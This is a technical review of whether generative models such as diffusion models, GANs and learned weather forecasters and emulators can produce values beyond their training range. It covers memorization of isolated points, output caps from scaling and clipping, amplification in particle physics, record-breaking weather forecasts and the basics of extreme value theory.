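Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion models copy isolated training points the most. They trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measured each training image's average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They matched each generated image to its closest training image and compared that distance with the distance to the second closest. The more isolated a training image was, the more often the generated images matched to it were near-copies. Real images held back from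 training showed almost no such pattern, so the geometry of the data alone does not explain it. Copying declined as the training set grew, but it persisted longest among isolated images.

The theory treats the model as a sum of small bumps centred on the training points. As the number of dimensions grows to infinity, the model starts copying training points wherever fewer than one is expected within a certain radius. Extrapolation for a single variable starts at the same threshold of one expected observation.

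Models of numerical tables also copy their training data. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) counts a generated row as a copy if its distance to the nearest training row is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By this measure, the share of copies reached 80% on one dataset and levelled off at 20% on another. Very small training sets led to more copying. These rates need a baseline, because new data can also meet the criterion. With one variable and evenly spaced training values, the criterion would flag half of all new values between them.

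*A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few training rows account for much of the copying. On the Adult dataset, 31% of generated rows were copies. When the researchers removed the 10% of training rows that the model had copied most and retrained it, the rate fell to 19%. Removing a random 10% lowered it to 26%. This would fit a model that mostly copies isolated rows, but Zhou and colleagues note that models also tend to memorise points that recur in the data.

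The ideal denoiser for a finite sample provably never leaves the training range, and Chen's smoothed score provably fills the gaps between evenly spaced points without going beyond the outermost points. It is only an inference that a model trained on a heavy-tailed numerical column will copy the largest values, produce few values between them and almost none above. Heavy-tailed samples are far from evenly spaced, and the work on isolated points relies on images and on a theory for very many dimensions.

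More optimistic theorems do not cover heavy tails either. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) proves that a coarsely trained diffusion model can fill in the surface on which the data lie more finely than the training points do. The proof assumes that the surface is bounded and that the data density on it stays above some positive level, which rules out a heavy tail. Farghly and colleagues also assume a bounded surface in their main theorem. The result of Shen and colleagues guarantees that the model reaches every part of the surface, but the frequencies can be off by a constant factor. An insurer's model could therefore generate claims of the right sizes at several times the right rate.

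### Settings that cap the output

Some common choices in data preparation and sampling cap the output regardless of what the network has learned. For example, min-max scaling maps the training minimum to 0 and the training maximum to 1. If the network ends in a sigmoid layer, whose output stays between 0 and 1, undoing the scaling can only give values within the training range. Scaling to the interval from −1 to 1 with a tanh layer has the same effect. Min-max scaling also pushes most values close together. In a Pareto sample of 10,000 with α = 2, the maximum is typically about 120, so 99% of the values fall in the lowest 8% of the scale.

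An empirical quantile transform replaces each value with its approximate rank in the training data, and often converts the ranks to a Gaussian scale. The version in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, maps new values outside the fitted range to the bounds of the output distribution, according to its documentation. If the training maximum is 40, values of 41 and 4,000 therefore get the same transformed value. An inverse that reads values off the same stored quantiles cannot return anything above the training maximum. Later methods avoid this limit by replacing the top of the transform with a fitted tail.

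The transform can also distort the tail below the ceiling. By default scikit-learn stores at most 1,000 quantiles, so in a sample of 100,000 the top 100 or so values fall between the last two. If the output scale is uniform and the inverse interpolates linearly between stored quantiles, generated values in the top 0.1% will be spread evenly from the 99.9% quantile to the training maximum. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, that range is typically from 32 to about 380. The generated values in it would average about 206, whereas the true average above the 99.9% quantile is 63. Such a model would produce too many very large values below the training maximum and none above it.

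Diffusion samplers often clip the denoised estimate at every step to the range of the scaled data. This makes sense for images, because pixel values have fixed limits, but with min-max scaled rainfall or insurance claims it lowers every estimate above the training maximum to that maximum. Some tools for tabular data can also clip each generated column to its training minimum and maximum. This prevents impossible values such as negative ages, but it also prevents a heavy-tailed column from exceeding its largest training value.

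Users can also cut the tail when they generate data. Truncated sampling discards noise values beyond a set limit, and low-temperature sampling multiplies the noise by a factor below 1. Both make the output more typical but less varied, and both damage the tail even when the generator is perfect. For example, a perfect generator could map one Gaussian noise variable exactly to a Pareto variable with α = 2. If the user discards noise values beyond ±2, the output stops at 6.6, which the true distribution exceeds once in 44 draws. With a temperature of 0.7, the output has no upper limit but exceeds 27 about 150 times less often than it should. The tail is still a power law, but its index rises from 2 to α/0.7², or about 4.

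Hard limits are fairly easy to detect. Clipping at the end of sampling leaves a cluster of generated values exactly equal to the training maximum, and with any hard limit at the maximum, no generated value exceeds it. If the data are independent and there are far more generated values than training values, a correct model will almost always produce some above the training maximum. If there are none, that is a good reason to check for hard limits before retraining the network.

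## Do trained generators produce values larger than any they saw?

Some trained generators produce values larger than any they saw, at least when the training sample is large and the data have a structure that a network can learn. Checking whether these values are realistic takes much more data than the model trains on. Researchers usually run a simulation to get a very large sample, train the model on a small part of it and compare the generated values with the full sample. The full sample contains values above the training maximum, so it shows how often such values should occur and how large they should be.

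### Particles in a turbulent flow

The clearest positive result comes from fluid dynamics. *Synthetic Lagrangian Turbulence by Generative Diffusion Models* (Li, Biferale and colleagues, 2023) trained diffusion models on the paths of tiny particles in a simulated turbulent flow. Occasionally a small, intense vortex traps a particle and whirls it around. The particle's acceleration can then reach 50 or 60 standard deviations, whereas a Gaussian variable practically never exceeds 10.

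The simulation supplied 327,680 paths, each recording a particle's velocity at 2,000 moments. The main model generates one velocity component at a time. One version, trained on all the data, generated 86 times as many paths as the simulation contains, and another, trained on only 10%, generated 22 times as many. The two versions agreed closely with each other and with the simulation, matching its accelerations up to 60 or 70 standard deviations. The generated tails also continued smoothly past the largest simulated values.

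Only part of this tests extrapolation. The full simulation is ten times as large as the smaller training set, so the tail of the version trained on that set can be checked down to probabilities about ten times lower than the set reaches. For a power law with α between 4 and 8, values that are ten times rarer are only 1.3 to 1.8 times as large. Beyond the largest simulated values there is no data for comparison, and the argument for accuracy is that the curves continue plausibly. All the new records from the version trained on the full data lie in that region.

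The sample was also very large, with almost 200 million velocity values in even 10% of the data, although neighbouring values are strongly correlated. The tail may not be heavy in the power-law sense. Li and colleagues report that the moments of the velocity changes converge up to the eighth order, which would not happen with an α of 8 or less. *Generative AI in Turbulence*, a 2026 review, still describes it as unknown how far such models generalise beyond the training distribution.

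The result is still surprising, because the ideal denoiser for a finite sample could never produce a larger change in velocity between two given moments than the training data contain. If the model trained on 10% of the data exceeded the range of that data, it must have departed from the ideal denoiser in a useful way.

One possible explanation is that the network combined familiar features in new ways. The acceleration of a circling particle is its speed times its rate of turning. Suppose the training data contain some very fast particles and some very rapid turns, but never both at once. A network that has learned the two features separately could combine them and produce an acceleration larger than any in the training data, even though the speed and the rate of turning both lie within the training range.

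### Extremes in the interior of the data

In *Can diffusion models capture extreme event statistics?*, Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis (2025) propose a criterion for predicting such successes before training. High-dimensional data often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. They conjecture that a diffusion model can learn this surface but not its boundary. If the extreme values of some quantity lie near the boundary, the model will fail to extend the tail of that quantity. If they lie in the interior, surrounded by ordinary data, the model can reach new extremes by interpolating.

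A record value can lie inside the region that the training data covers, as two overlapping waves illustrate. Suppose both waves have the same wavelength, a height of 1 and a random phase. Their combined height is 2 when the phases coincide and 0 when they are opposite. On a map with the two phases as axes, the highest waves lie along the diagonal, with lower waves on both sides. A generator that fills gaps in this map will sometimes produce two phases closer together than any pair in the training data, and therefore a higher wave than any it trained on, but never one above 2.

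A single variable has no such interior, because all the other data lie on one side of the largest value. The criterion therefore predicts that a diffusion model trained on one heavy-tailed column will not extend that column's tail.

To locate the extremes in data with thousands of dimensions, Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis use BRIM, an older algorithm for finding the edges of clusters. It starts from a distance δ, which the user chooses, and does the following for each data point p:

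1. Collect all data points within distance δ of p, including p itself.
2. Among these, find the point that has the most neighbours within δ. The direction from p to this point should lead towards the bulk of the data.
3. Divide the neighbourhood in two with a flat cut through p, at right angles to that direction.
4. Count the points on each side, and divide the count on the bulk side by the count on the other side. This ratio is the boundary degree of p.

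An interior point might have 52 points on one side and 48 on the other, which gives a boundary degree of about 1.1. An edge point might have 95 and 5, which gives 19. Rotating or shifting the data does not change the ratio, but changing δ does. If δ is too large, the neighbourhoods blur the shape of the data, and if it is too small, they contain too few points to show where the bulk lies.

Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis tested the criterion on three data sets, including the turbulence data. For each, the quantity of interest was the difference between two entries of the same data point, such as the velocities at two moments.

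| | Ball | Waves | Turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per data point | 2,000 | 8,192 | 2,000 |
| Training points | 15,000 | about 3,700 | about 98,000 |
| Reference points | about 330,000 | 57,000 | 983,040 |
| Where the extremes lie | near the boundary | mostly in the interior | partly in the interior |
| Generated tail | fails beyond ±0.2 | right shape, wrong probability | matches the reference |

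In the turbulence column, each velocity component of a path is a separate data point. For this data set, Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis computed only the boundary degrees and took the generated tail from the plot by Li and colleagues.

### How strong is the evidence for the criterion?

All three outcomes agree with the conjecture, but in the one failure the model did not reproduce the tail even well inside its training range, so this was not really a failure to extrapolate. Each point in the ball has a random direction and a random distance Y from the centre, where Y follows a Weibull distribution with P(Y > y) = exp(−y^1.5). This implies that about 0.08% of the differences are larger than 0.2 in size. The training set contains about 30 million differences, so about 25,000 of them should exceed 0.2, and the largest should be around 0.5.

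The Weibull tail is also lighter than an exponential one, so the test does not involve heavy-tailed data. The ball has no true boundary, because Y, like any heavy-tailed variable, has no upper limit. For unbounded data, the "boundary" can only mean the edge of the sample, which moves outwards as the sample grows.

The wave data come from the Majda–McLaughlin–Tabak model, a simplified equation for waves in one dimension. Each of the 300 simulations started from 30 waves with random phases, and some combinations of phases can produce an extreme wave. Although each data point has 8,192 numbers, Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis estimate that the data have only about four dimensions. The diffusion model reproduced the shape of the tail out to ±1.5 but not its probability. Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis suggest that the density's sharp peak at zero may be responsible, because it takes many data points to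 learn.

An error in the probability is serious for risk estimates. If the generated tail has the right shape but half the right height, extreme waves occur half as often as they should, and a one-in-100-year wave looks like a one-in-200-year wave. Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis also judge the tails from plotted curves and do not count the values above the training maximum, so readers cannot compare their results with the 1/(n+1) benchmark.

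Their classification favours the interior. They call a point extreme if its largest difference is more than two standard deviations above the mean, a much weaker condition than exceeding the training maximum. They call it interior if its boundary degree is less than one standard deviation above the mean. In any set of numbers, at most half can lie one standard deviation or more above the mean, so at least half of all points count as interior whatever the data.

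In the turbulence data, the share of extreme paths in the interior depended on δ. For velocity changes over the shortest interval, the share was at least 70%, but for the longest interval it fell to about 46% at one value of δ. At that value, extreme paths were near the boundary more often than paths in general. The generated tail also matched the simulation for the longest interval, which is hard to reconcile with the criterion.

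The three data sets also differ in many other ways. The ball fills all 2,000 of its dimensions, whereas the wave data have about four, and the turbulence model had more than six times as many training points as the ball model. Any of these differences could explain why the ball model did worse. A better test would keep the number of dimensions and the sample size fixed and change only where the extremes lie. Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis expect the criterion to hold for other generators, such as GANs, but they tested only diffusion models.

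### Can generated data be worth more than the training data?

Particle physicists have studied a related question because their simulations of collisions are slow. They want to simulate a limited number of collisions, or events, train a generator on them and use it to produce the rest faster. This is useful only if the generated events describe the true distribution better than the training events do.

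The amplification factor measures the gain from using a model's output instead of its training sample. If a model trains on 100 events, and an unlimited supply of its output matches the true distribution as closely as 500 true events would, the factor is 5. A factor below 1 means that the training sample matches the true distribution better than the model's output does.

In *GANplifying Event Samples*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN on 100 points from a mixture of two Gaussians. They divided the true distribution into intervals of equal probability and compared the share of generated points in each interval with the correct share. With 10 to 50 intervals, 10,000 generated points matched the true distribution as closely as 150 to 500 points drawn from it would. In five dimensions, with the space divided into 7,776 cells, a GAN trained on 500 points did as well as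 a true sample about 25 times the size of its training set. Most of those cells contained no training points, so the gain came from filling gaps. In a two-dimensional version, the improvement was largest where the data were dense rather than at the edges.

Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, looked at the tail separately. Their test data form a ring in two dimensions or a shell in four, with a Gaussian spread around a radius of 1. They divided the data by radius into 20 bands of equal probability. In the second band from the inside, the amplification factor was 2.6 in two dimensions and 1.9 in four. In the outermost band, it was below 1 in two dimensions and close to 0 in four.

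A sample of 1,000 has about 50 points in the outermost 5%, so this is another case of a model losing the tail inside the training range. The spread is Gaussian, so the problem can occur without a heavy tail.

A simple fit in the same paper shows the opposite pattern. Bahl and colleagues take data from a Gaussian with a known width and estimate only its mean. Their formula compares the resulting error in a region's probability with the error from counting data points there. For the region between 0 and 0.5 standard deviations, they get an amplification factor of 70. The same formula gives about 1.6 for all values above the mean, 69 for values above three standard deviations and 1,800 for values above four. The gain grows towards the tail because there are few data points there and the fit relies on the assumed shape instead. If that shape is wrong, the estimate can be far off, and the amplification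 factor does not account for that error.

Built-in knowledge also helped in a realistic case. Bahl and colleagues trained flow-matching models on 500,000 simulated events that each produced a pair of top quarks. They then examined events in which the pair had a combined mass between 2 and 2.2 TeV, a range that contains only about 400 of the training events. In a test against 8 million further events, a standard transformer had an amplification factor of 0.06, while two networks that build in the symmetries of special relativity had factors of 0.9 and 1.7.

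With four additional jets of particles in each event, only about 40 of 200,000 training events fall in the same range, and the estimated factors rise to about 10 for the two specialised networks. The reference sample was too small to confirm this, and Bahl and colleagues warn that their estimates can be too optimistic when there are few training events. In both cases the range contains training events, so the result is about how precisely a model can learn a sparse region, not whether it can produce values larger than any in the training data.

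Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, describe amplification as extrapolation in resolution. A smooth network can fill in finer detail than the training sample shows if the true distribution is also smooth, but it cannot learn a feature absent from the training data. They therefore consider amplification reasonable for well-understood simulations but not for experimental measurements, which may contain unknown features. The same caution would apply to insurance claims and flood records, which are also measurements.

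A good analysis may not benefit even from a real gain. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) gives the example of an analyst who throws away half of the simulated events before starting. The analyst could recover the lost information by training a GAN on all the events and analysing a large generated sample, but a better analysis would have used all the events in the first place. Diefenbacher and colleagues make a similar point about curve fitting. If the data follow a parabola, fitting a parabola to generated points should give no better result than fitting it to the original ones. Similarly, an insurer who fits a generalised Pareto distribution to a million generated claims learns no more about the tail than by fitting it to the real claims, although the larger sample makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

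### Asking for a larger circle

In all these tests, the model determines the size of its output. Some generators instead let the user specify the size, so tests can check whether a model can produce a value larger than any in its training data, separately from how often it does so.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simple pictures, such as a single circle on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas. Each circle was labelled with its radius, and the training radii were the whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. They then requested circles with other radii. A picture passed if the drawn circle overlapped almost completely with the correct one, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius.

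The models' pictures passed every time for radii in the training data and 97% of the time for radii in between, such as 12.5. Beyond the training range, at least half the pictures from each of the three training runs passed at radii up to 24, but fewer than half passed from 27 upwards. The circles that failed were still larger than any in the training data, but they were the wrong size and began to look square.

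The limit moved when Sethi and colleagues changed the training range, as single runs with three different ranges show:

| Training radii (pixels) | Radii drawn correctly |
|---|---|
| 9 to 16 | 5 to 18 |
| 5 to 20 | 3 to 24 |
| 11 to 26 | 7 to at least 32 |

A circle of radius 20 was too large for the first model, but the second drew it perfectly. The limit therefore depends on the training data, not on how hard a circle of a given size is to draw.

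Accuracy just outside the training range was 80% with 80,000 training pictures and 78% with 10,000, a difference within the variation between runs. A network with 14 times as many parameters did no better on size. How the requested radius entered the network mattered more. The default method passes the number through a linear layer, so a request for 25 is a larger input of the same kind as a request for 20. On a test that included radii up to 30, this method gave 52% accuracy outside the training range. Encoding the number as a set of sine and cosine waves, a standard method in transformers, gave 7%, and describing the size in a sentence gave 0%.

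The models in the table produce radii at least 12% to 23% larger than the largest in training. That would be far too little for a heavy tail, where the largest new value can be several times the training maximum. However, the training radii were evenly spread over a narrow range, so the test does not show how the models would handle heavy-tailed sizes.

The models did much better with new combinations. In one experiment, Sethi and colleagues varied the size and position of the circle and withheld some combinations from training. A model trained on about a quarter of the combinations drew the right size for 46% of the withheld ones. Training on half of them raised this to 96%, and training on three quarters raised it to 99.7%. But the model trained on three quarters drew the right size only 22% of the time when given a radius larger than any in training. Training on more combinations also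 improved accuracy for most other pairs of properties, but not for the pairing of shape with number of objects. In a separate experiment on colour and shape with a fixed number of pictures, training on more combinations helped, but training on more pictures of each combination did not.

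## Do weather models produce record-breaking events?

Weather forecasting provides the largest real-world test of learned models on values outside their training range. Most of these models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They take the current state of the atmosphere, predict the state a few hours later, and repeat this on their own output. A deterministic model gives one forecast for each starting state. Other models also take in random noise, so they can produce an ensemble of forecasts from the same start. The usual benchmarks are two physics-based systems from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts: HRES, a single high-resolution forecast, and the IFS ensemble, with 50 forecasts from slightly different starts.

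### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, a deterministic model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 with the strongest storms removed. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team deleted every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, along with the two snapshots before it. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories. For a control version, they deleted the same number of snapshots at random but kept the strong cyclones.

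The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times and ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm. The spread in the forecasts therefore came from differences between the trained networks and between the starting states, not from input noise.

The control did about as well as the model trained on all the data, and both made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones failed to predict the storms' strength. When it started a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, it deepened the storm at first, but the deepening slowed near 988 and the pressure barely fell below 980. When it started a day after the crossing, it forecast that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.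 Yet this version predicted the storms' tracks and ordinary global weather about as well as the full model, so standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

The reduced training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Storms there draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than from condensing water vapour, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. The network was therefore trained on low pressures, but not on low pressures in tropical cyclones.

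Removing strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin worsened the forecasts much less. Versions of the model trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still predicted that every test storm in that basin would intensify, many of them to well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the full model. This fits the interior-or-boundary criterion, since a storm unlike any in one basin's training data can still lie among similar storms from another basin.

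The deletion may also have made the task harder than predicting a natural record. It removed the last 12 hours before each storm crossed 988 hPa but kept the hours after the storm had weakened again. Near that level, the remaining data therefore show storms that leveled off or weakened and hardly any that kept deepening. A network that learned this pattern would predict slower deepening near 988 hPa, as FourCastNet did. The test storms also reached pressures far below 988 hPa, whereas many natural records exceed the previous one only slightly.

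### Records in single forecasts

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested weather models on records that occurred naturally. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. One heatwave can account for thousands of these, because each grid cell and time counts separately.

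Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three deterministic learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and they contained fewer records than occurred. These errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme training value.

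Individual events show similar errors but no consistent winner. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, all deterministic:

- **Pacific Northwest heatwave, 2021.** Temperatures reached 49.6 °C and beat Canada's record by 4.6 °C. More than a week ahead, the learned models' errors were up to three times as large as in the ordinary summer of 2022, or more, and those of HRES up to twice as large. HRES was also more accurate at lead times up to 6.5 days, which it had not been in 2022.
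- **South Asian humid heatwave, 2023.** The learned models underestimated the combined effect of heat and humidity over Bangladesh more than HRES did. None of them predicts humidity at the surface, so Pasche and colleagues had to substitute values from a nearby pressure level.
- **North American winter storm, 2021.** GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES in a badly affected Texas city. At long lead times, all the forecasts for the region were too warm.

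### Why an average rarely breaks a record

Another reason deterministic models produce weak extremes is that training on squared error leads them to predict the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's maximum will be 36 °C with probability 80% and 42 °C with probability 20%. The best forecast under squared error is 37.2 °C. If the old record is 40 °C, this forecast falls below it, despite the 20% chance of a new record. Even a model that had learned these probabilities exactly would give the same forecast.

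Looking only at days on which a record fell adds a further bias. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that even an ideal average forecast underestimates such outcomes, and that the gap can grow as they become more extreme. In the simplest case, the forecast and its error are independent and Gaussian, and the forecast explains a share R² of the variance. When the outcome is y degrees above normal, the forecast is on average R²·y degrees above normal. With R² = 0.9, the forecast is on average 1 degree too low when the outcome is 10 degrees above normal, and 1.5 degrees too low when it is 15 degrees above. Errors that grow linearly with the size of the record are therefore not evidence of a cap.

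This explains why deterministic models forecast too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES did better on the records that occurred. If HRES were a random draw from the correct distribution, it would forecast records at the right rate. But on days when records fell, it would on average be too low by as much as the mean forecast, and its random scatter would make its typical error larger. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, found that HRES was above the IFS ensemble mean for more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random draw would be above it about half the time.

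The data used for scoring may be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis, which is its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison, scoring all the models against the same reference. For two-day forecasts of temperature records, the learned models had smaller errors when the reference was ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors when it was the HRES analysis. For the strength of wind records, HRES did better against both references. The evidence that physics-based models forecast records better is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

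### Ensembles generated from noise

An ensemble can give a record a realistic probability even if the ensemble mean stays below the record. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures in 2022. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, a diffusion model. WeatherNext 2 feeds noise into several networks trained on the continuous ranked probability score. The table shows their results for heat records. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not.

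| | IFS ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the ensemble | varied starts, physics-based model | noise, diffusion | noise, several networks |
| Records above every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records forecast per 100 observed, three days ahead | 68 | about 105 | 103 |
| Improvement in Brier score over IFS, three days ahead | – | 21% | 24% |
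| Weather-station records above every forecast | 62–63% | 50–52% | 50–52% |

The temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than in every IFS forecast made 12 or 36 hours earlier. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

Some of this advantage comes from better calibration. The IFS ensemble has too little spread near the surface, and a simple statistical correction cut its share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned models. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records about 40% too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

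Every row of the table except the last uses the HRES analysis as the reference, and both learned models had been fine-tuned on that analysis. In 2022, it contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The two learned models lost much of their lead when scored against ERA5, but they still beat the IFS ensemble's Brier score for records by 7% to 19% when scored against weather stations.

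Van Velthoven and colleagues examined events further beyond the records, measuring the distance in standard deviations of the local monthly maximum. They also included the years up to 2021 in the historical record, which matters because WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to then. They tested it alongside three other ensembles that rely on randomness inside the model: ArchesWeatherGen, which uses flow matching; GenCast-mini, a small diffusion model; and U-Cast, which randomly switches off parts of its networks.

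In two-day heat forecasts, the learned ensembles had better tail scores than the IFS ensemble, by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% two standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 values in 2022 were that extreme, and the IFS ensemble forecast such heat eight times as often as it occurred. The learned models scored better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. On those 28 values, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the IFS ensemble.

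The results for cold were more convincing. On the 203 values more than two standard deviations beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2's tail error was about half that of the IFS ensemble. The results for wind were mixed. ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the IFS ensemble throughout, whereas GenCast-mini's two-day forecasts had a tail score at the old record 29% worse than the ensemble's. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast the most extreme winds five times too often.

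These are all local records, so they may not test extrapolation. A temperature of 40 °C broke records in London but is ordinary in Baghdad, and a global model trains on data from both. Temperature is also not heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall, which has a heavier tail, because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases.

### Better tracks, weak winds

Learned ensembles now predict cyclone tracks very well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms. The operational GenCast did so for 78%.

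However, tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, so this is weak evidence about extrapolation. Unusual tracks are a harder test. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, a deterministic model, beat physics-based models on tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

Both learned ensembles also made the peak winds too weak, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. These models do not average over outcomes as a deterministic model does, so the weak winds may instead come from the training data. ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, and the generated storms resembled those in ERA5 even though both models were later fine-tuned on the stronger storms in the HRES analysis.

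### Forecasting an extreme is easier than generating one

All these tests start from observed weather, and the starting state often contains much of the extreme already. Two days before a heatwave peaks, the high-pressure system behind it is usually in place, and the model only has to carry it forward. If x is the state of the atmosphere two days earlier, the overall probability of a record is

P(record) = ∫ P(record | x) p(x) dx.

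A forecast test checks only P(record | x), the probability of a record given the starting state x. The starting states are taken from real weather, so they already occur at the right frequency. A model that generates weather unconditionally also has to get p(x) right, including how often the rare states that lead to records occur.

Small errors in a forecasting step can become large errors in the frequency of extreme events. Suppose each day's temperature anomaly is 0.90 times the previous day's plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a model has learned 0.88 instead. After an anomaly of 10, the model predicts 8.8 for the next day instead of 9.0, a small error compared with the noise. But if the model runs freely for a long time, its anomalies exceed 10 only about one-sixth as often as they should.

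An extreme starting state does not guarantee an extreme forecast either. FourCastNet weakened the strong cyclones it started from, and *WIND* (2026) notes that learned models started in a warmer climate tend to drift back towards the climate of their training data. But a model can produce an extreme storm from a suitable starting state. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona that would send it along a path like Hurricane Sandy's. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The search does not measure how often the model would produce such a storm unaided.

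Climate emulators come closer to unconditional generation because they run freely for years. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Gan Zhang, 2026) found that versions of ACE2, a deterministic emulator, largely reproduced the temperature extremes of their training data. Versions trained on a physics-based model also copied its excess of hot days. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator of a global storm-resolving model* (Kwa, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten years of output at 3 km resolution matched the reference model up to the 99.9999th percentile. A global map at this resolution has about 57 million cells, so a single snapshot would contain about 57 values above that level, and agreement at that percentile is still well within the range of the training data.

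Sun and colleagues warn that even very long emulator runs may contain no reliable information about events rarer than those in the training data. Checking this would require a reference dataset covering at least several hundred years. ERA5 is too short, but a physics-based climate model could generate one. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) instead applies extreme value theory to a huge amount of emulator output. As with the insurer's million generated claims, the larger sample cannot correct a tail that the model has learned wrongly.

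## How does extreme value theory estimate what was never observed?

An insurer with 1,000 recorded claims may want to estimate the size that only one claim in 10,000 exceeds. Without an assumption about the tail, the obvious estimate is the largest claim on record, which would also be the estimate for one claim in a million. *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (2020) points out that this happens for every probability below 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Extreme value theory extrapolates past the largest observation by assuming that the largest observations already follow a simple pattern that continues.

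### Two limit theorems

Balkema, de Haan and Pickands found the pattern for values above a high threshold u in the mid-1970s. For most well-known distributions, each u has a scale σ such that

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) for y > 0,

and the approximation becomes exact as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution. The right-hand side is the tail of the generalised Pareto distribution. Its scale σ depends on u, but in the limit its shape parameter ξ does not.

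An older theorem, from work by Fisher and Tippett (1928) and Gnedenko (1943), concerns the largest value in a block of observations, such as all the days in a year. Subtract a suitable constant from this maximum and divide by another. If the result settles down to a proper distribution as the blocks get longer, that distribution must be

P(M ≤ y) = exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)),

up to a shift and a change of scale. This is the generalised extreme value distribution.

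*The coupling method in extreme value theory* (Bobbia, Dombry and Varron, 2019) explains that the two theorems share one condition and lead to the same ξ. For heavy tails, this condition is called regular variation. Let U(t) be the level that one draw in t exceeds. As t grows, U(tx)/U(t) must approach x^ξ, so far enough into the tail, an event x times rarer is about x^ξ times as large. With ξ = 0.5, events that are 100 times rarer are about ten times as large. A few distributions fail the general condition. A tail of 1/log(x) fails because it is heavier than any power law, and the Poisson distribution fails because its tail probability falls in jumps that stay too large however high the threshold. The basic theorems also assume independent draws from a single distribution.

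If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite level, u + σ/|ξ|. The uniform distribution, for example, has ξ = −1. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail, which is the limit for both the Gaussian and the lognormal. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law.

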